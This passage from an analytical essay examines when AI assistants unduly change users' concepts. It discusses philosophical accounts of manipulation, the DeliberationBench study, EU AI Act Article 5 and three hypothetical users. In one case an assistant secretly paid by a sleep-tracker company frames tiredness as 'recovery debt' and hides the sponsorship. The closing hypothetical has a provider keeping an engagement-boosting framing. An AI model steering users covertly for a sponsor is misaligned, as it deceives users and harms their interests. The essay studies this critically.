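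People don't notice much of what affects them, just as readers overlooked the crime metaphor, so unawareness alone can't be enough to make an influence undue. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonably dependable assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet doesn't need to know the psychology of disgust, because she correctly assumes that health officials want her to quit. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, her assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden. Ruth presumably assumes that her assistant mentions resilience because it is relevant to her question.

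Susser and colleagues also require that someone intentionally hide the influence. People expect to miss some causes of their choices, but they don't expect another person to be meddling.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that people can manipulate others in plain sight. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The daughter may see exactly what he is doing, yet she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also finds it odd that a car salesman's trick should stop being manipulation because the customer spots it, when the salesman has behaved no differently.

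Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so.

Susser and colleagues answer the salesman example by focusing on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick therefore still qualifies when a customer sees through it. They hold that the target of an open guilt trip either cannot resist, and is coerced, or can resist and simply acts on bad reasons. This second reply is less convincing, because few people would call the father's behaviour coercion, and "she acted on bad reasons" leaves out his part.

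On both accounts, manipulation requires somebody to have an aim, and this shared requirement matters more for AI assistants. If nobody wanted Ruth to see her exhaustion as a personal problem, the change in her categories is not manipulation on either account.

### What the person would say about it

Another approach is to tell Ruth where her new category came from and which others she could have used, and then ask whether she wants to keep it. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher Allen Wood, who holds that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse if they considered the matter" clearly and without error. They accept only part of his view, because they care more about awareness than about rationality, but it suggests using this test for any change in concepts, intended or not.

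This test leaves the judgement to the person whose concepts changed. Carmita Wood's change clearly does not count as undue influence, since she knew how the group had arrived at the phrase "sexual harassment" and could compare it with "personal reasons".

A new concept can supply the standards by which a person judges it. In March, Ruth might have asked whether thinking about resilience would put another nurse on the ward, but by May she might approve of it because it gives her something to do tonight. The more completely an assistant changed her thinking, the more likely she would be to endorse the change.

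People can't judge their own concepts without using concepts, but researchers can make it harder for them to answer out of habit. They could show Ruth her description from March, let someone who believes the staffing explanation make the best case for it, and ask her what would count against her present view. Suppose she replies that the rota hasn't changed in three years, whereas her sleep has improved in six weeks. In March, Ruth would have recognised that as a reason, even if she disagreed. An endorsement deserves more weight if it makes sense from both the old and new points of view than if it makes sense only from the new one.

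Learning the source can also distort the answer. Someone who dislikes AI companies might reject an accurate category because an AI company's product suggested it. To test for this, researchers could tell a random half of users about the alternatives only, and the other half about both the alternatives and the source. The first half would learn the source at the end. If many more people reject the category in the group told the source at the start, the additional rejections are probably because of where the category came from rather than how well it fits.

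### DeliberationBench and informed discussion

A person's own verdict depends on what she knows, so one could ask instead what people in her position would think after a well-informed discussion. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are meant to measure this. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and then take the survey again.

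Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use the results of deliberative polls as a benchmark for the influence of language models. They see an initial reason to think a model's influence is acceptable if conversations with it change people's opinions in the same directions as deliberation did. People who disagree about whether support for nuclear power should rise or fall can still agree that deliberation is a fair way to find out.

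The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned elections, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 US adults online and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, chatted with the model and rated the proposals again.

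Three-quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss the policy topic with the model. The rest were a control group and chatted about travel. The control group mattered because half of the topics were about chatbots, and simply using one might change people's views of how chatbots should behave. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent between two and ten messages.

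About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages are calculated from the size of each change regardless of direction, so they include people who answered 6 and then 7 without changing their minds.

For their main result, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal with the change after deliberation. They found a positive association for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but found none in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

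They conclude that the policy discussions themselves caused the resemblance. That is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large (about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255), so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. Testing whether the association was stronger after policy discussions than after travel chats would be better evidence than finding that only one was significant.

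The conversations had only some of the effects of deliberation. In the original polls, opinions became less spread out, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. After the conversations, the spread increased slightly and the party gap barely changed (+0.03). The increase in spread did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may get more of what they want to hear from models than from political opponents, but they did not test this.

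The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although participants rated them quite differently. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. As in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, how much people liked an assistant was a poor predictor of how much it influenced them.

A positive association is also a lenient test. Suppose deliberation changed average support for three proposals by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6, and a model changed it by +1.4, +0.6 and −0.2. The correlation is 1, although the model made people 0.4 points more favourable to every proposal than deliberation did. A company that benefited from all three proposals could have a model with this bias, and the correlation would not reveal it. Comparing the sizes of the changes as well as their pattern would.

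Deliberation is an imperfect guide, since somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the facts that their standard comes from Western liberal democracy, all their data are American, and old polls go out of date. They left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed. A model might also give people better information than a poll did, and the benchmark would then count its influence as worse. The researchers therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one and advise against training models to match the polls.

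### What a version for categories would need

DeliberationBench scores attitudes, so it would have missed what happened to Ruth. The old polls also recorded only ratings, so a version for categories would need new deliberations in which people describe problems and sort cases before and after the discussion.

The briefing would be harder to balance, because organisers who call a booklet "Staff wellbeing" have begun to categorise exhaustion before anyone opens it. They could ask nurses, managers, union representatives and occupational doctors each to write a section in their own terms, and let the participants decide what kind of problem exhaustion is.

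The benchmark would also need many topics. Exhaustion alone would give one comparison, whereas DeliberationBench had 65. Researchers could add topics such as debt, truancy and quarrels between neighbours, each with its own set of cards and at least two sensible ways to sort them. Each topic would need many discussion groups, because a small group can settle on an odd category and stick to it, as the pairs did in the experiment with "crab" and "bunny".

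Researchers could then compare the changes. Suppose deliberation moved nurses' sorting scores by 0.2 towards workplace problems, while an assistant moved them by 0.3 towards personal difficulties. Researchers would then have a reason to read the conversations and find out what the assistant had left out, although the opposite directions would not prove that the assistant was wrong.

Average scores could still miss one of the main benefits of discussion. A nurse might gain a second way of seeing exhaustion but sort the cards as before. To detect that, researchers would have to test whether she can sort them another way.

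### Keeping the other categories available

A change in someone's concepts can be judged objectionable solely because it leaves her less able to use alternative categories. People often correct a mistake by noticing that another description fits better. Someone who can no longer think of the other description has lost a way to discover that she is wrong, whoever caused the loss and however good their intentions.

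After Ruth has sorted the cards her own way, a researcher could ask her to sort them again as a union representative might, and to say what each group of workers needs. If she can do both, she still has the category of staffing problems, even if she prefers another. Carmita Wood's change also meets this standard, because she could still recognise flirting and explain why the professor's behaviour was something else.

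Good teaching often leads people to drop categories. Doctors used to blame most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until researchers showed that a bacterium causes many of them. Teaching a medical student to stop thinking of ulcers as a disease caused by worry doesn't wrong her.

A defender of the standard can distinguish using a category from believing in it. The student can still say what the stress theory would predict and why doctors gave it up. She also doesn't need to be able to use every discarded category, only those that well-informed people still defend. Deciding which ones those are takes some judgement about the subject, so the standard still relies partly on informed discussion.

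Ruth might easily sort the cards by staffing if a researcher suggested it, but nobody suggests it when she is at home deciding whether to cut her hours. A category she can use only when prompted is partly lost to her, so a fair test would also record which categories she thinks of without prompting.

### What EU law prohibits

European law sets a much higher bar than any of these standards. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and companies that violate it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

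- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

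The European Commission says that no human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A system might, for instance, pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. In this respect, the law covers more than Susser and colleagues' definition. However, the Commission's guidelines exempt incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely.

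A slow change of vocabulary would rarely meet the other conditions. An assistant that often mentions resilience because its sources do is not using a subliminal or deceptive technique. A secret instruction never to mention staffing would be more suspect, because the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content.

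Even then, using the word "burnout" is not itself a decision. Ruth would have to do something she otherwise would not have done, such as turning down a job on a better-staffed ward, and the technique would need a plausible causal link to that choice. The guidelines exclude minor influence and lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy.

The harm must also be significant. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some to exercise excessively without rest or water, causing one to have a heart attack. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate over time, so slowness is not in itself a defence. But it would be hard to show that six weeks of talk about resilience had significantly harmed Ruth, when the short-staffed nights were already wearing her out.

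The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the prohibition authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Lawmakers have since added bans to Article 5 on other matters, which since 2 December 2026 have covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

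Influence that Article 5 permits may still break other laws. EU consumer law, for example, prohibits misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. According to the guidelines, even accurate information can be misleading under consumer law if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions.

### Nadia, Owen and Ruth

The standards lead to different conclusions for different users. Nadia, a teacher, tells her AI assistant that she has become lazy. She falls asleep at seven, always feels cold and has put on weight. The assistant says these can be signs of an underactive thyroid and suggests a blood test. Her doctor confirms the diagnosis, and she stops thinking of her tiredness as laziness.

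Owen drives a delivery van for 60 hours a week. A company that sells sleep trackers secretly pays the provider of his AI assistant to have it describe tiredness as "recovery debt", which the company says its tracker measures. The assistant gives accurate advice about sleep, but it never mentions the payment and seldom mentions working hours. After a month, Owen says he has recovery debt, buys the tracker and sleeps a little better, but he no longer considers asking for shorter shifts.

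Ruth is the third user. Nobody paid for her assistant to talk about resilience, and nobody wanted her to forget about staffing. This table gives the most likely verdict for each of them:

| Standard | Nadia | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intentionally hid the influence | Met | Not met | Met |
| The person would endorse the change | Met | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Informed deliberation would lead to a similar change | Met, if the group knows her test results | Probably not met | Probably not met |
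| The person can still use rival categories | Met | Met, if someone asks about his hours | Met, if someone asks about staffing |

Nadia's change is clearly acceptable, but her case shows how a benchmark based on group averages could give the wrong result. A group discussing why teachers are tired would mostly talk about workload, and would be right about most teachers. If an assistant suggested a thyroid test to Nadia, it would appear to have led her away from the group's informed view, even though it had given her the correct explanation. Researchers could avoid this by giving the group the details of her case, including the blood test.

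The hidden payment is enough to make the influence on Owen objectionable on Susser and colleagues' account, even if he is glad of the result. His position is like that of the martini lover whose friends posted the articles. The endorsement standard is less decisive because he might want to keep the idea of recovery debt for the better sleep yet be furious that a company paid to put it in his head. A researcher who asked only whether he wanted to keep the idea would miss his objection to how he got it.

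Suppose the assistant had said at the start of every conversation that a tracker company sponsored its advice on tiredness. The influence would no longer be hidden and Owen could discount it, so the charge of manipulation would no longer apply. But he might not bother to discount it, and he could still stop considering his working hours as an explanation for his tiredness, just as he did before.

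The standards differ most on Ruth's case. Susser and colleagues' definition doesn't apply, because nobody intended to hide anything. Klenk's probably doesn't either, unless someone wanted her to think about resilience. A company that wanted her to return every evening, and didn't care whether its methods gave her good reasons to, could be manipulating her into using the assistant more, but that would be a different complaint from one about her categories.

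Yet a well-informed group of nurses would be unlikely to drop staffing from a discussion of exhaustion on a ward that is two nurses short. If the organisers briefed them only with a summary of the published trials, most of which test programmes for individuals, the group might move towards resilience as well. Ruth's verdict could depend on whether she answers with the priorities she had in March or those she has in May.

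The hidden-influence standard is the most useful for judging a company's conduct, because it identifies a wrongdoer even when the user is no worse off. But it is too narrow to cover all undue influence, since an unintended change can leave a user with the same blind spot as a change someone paid for. In Ruth's case, it matters more that she no longer thinks of staffing without a prompt, while informed people still consider it a serious explanation. That is enough reason to show her the alternative and let her decide, without accusing anyone of manipulating her.

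Ruth's case would also look different if the provider knew about the effect. Suppose the company ran the trial with nurses, found that its assistant made staffing come to mind less readily, and left the assistant unchanged because nurses who focused on resilience used it more. Ruth's conversations would be the same, but she would be wrong to assume that the assistant stressed resilience only because it was relevant to her question, and the company would be choosing not to tell her. The company would also find it harder to call the effect incidental under EU law if significant harm were likely and it had done nothing to prevent it.
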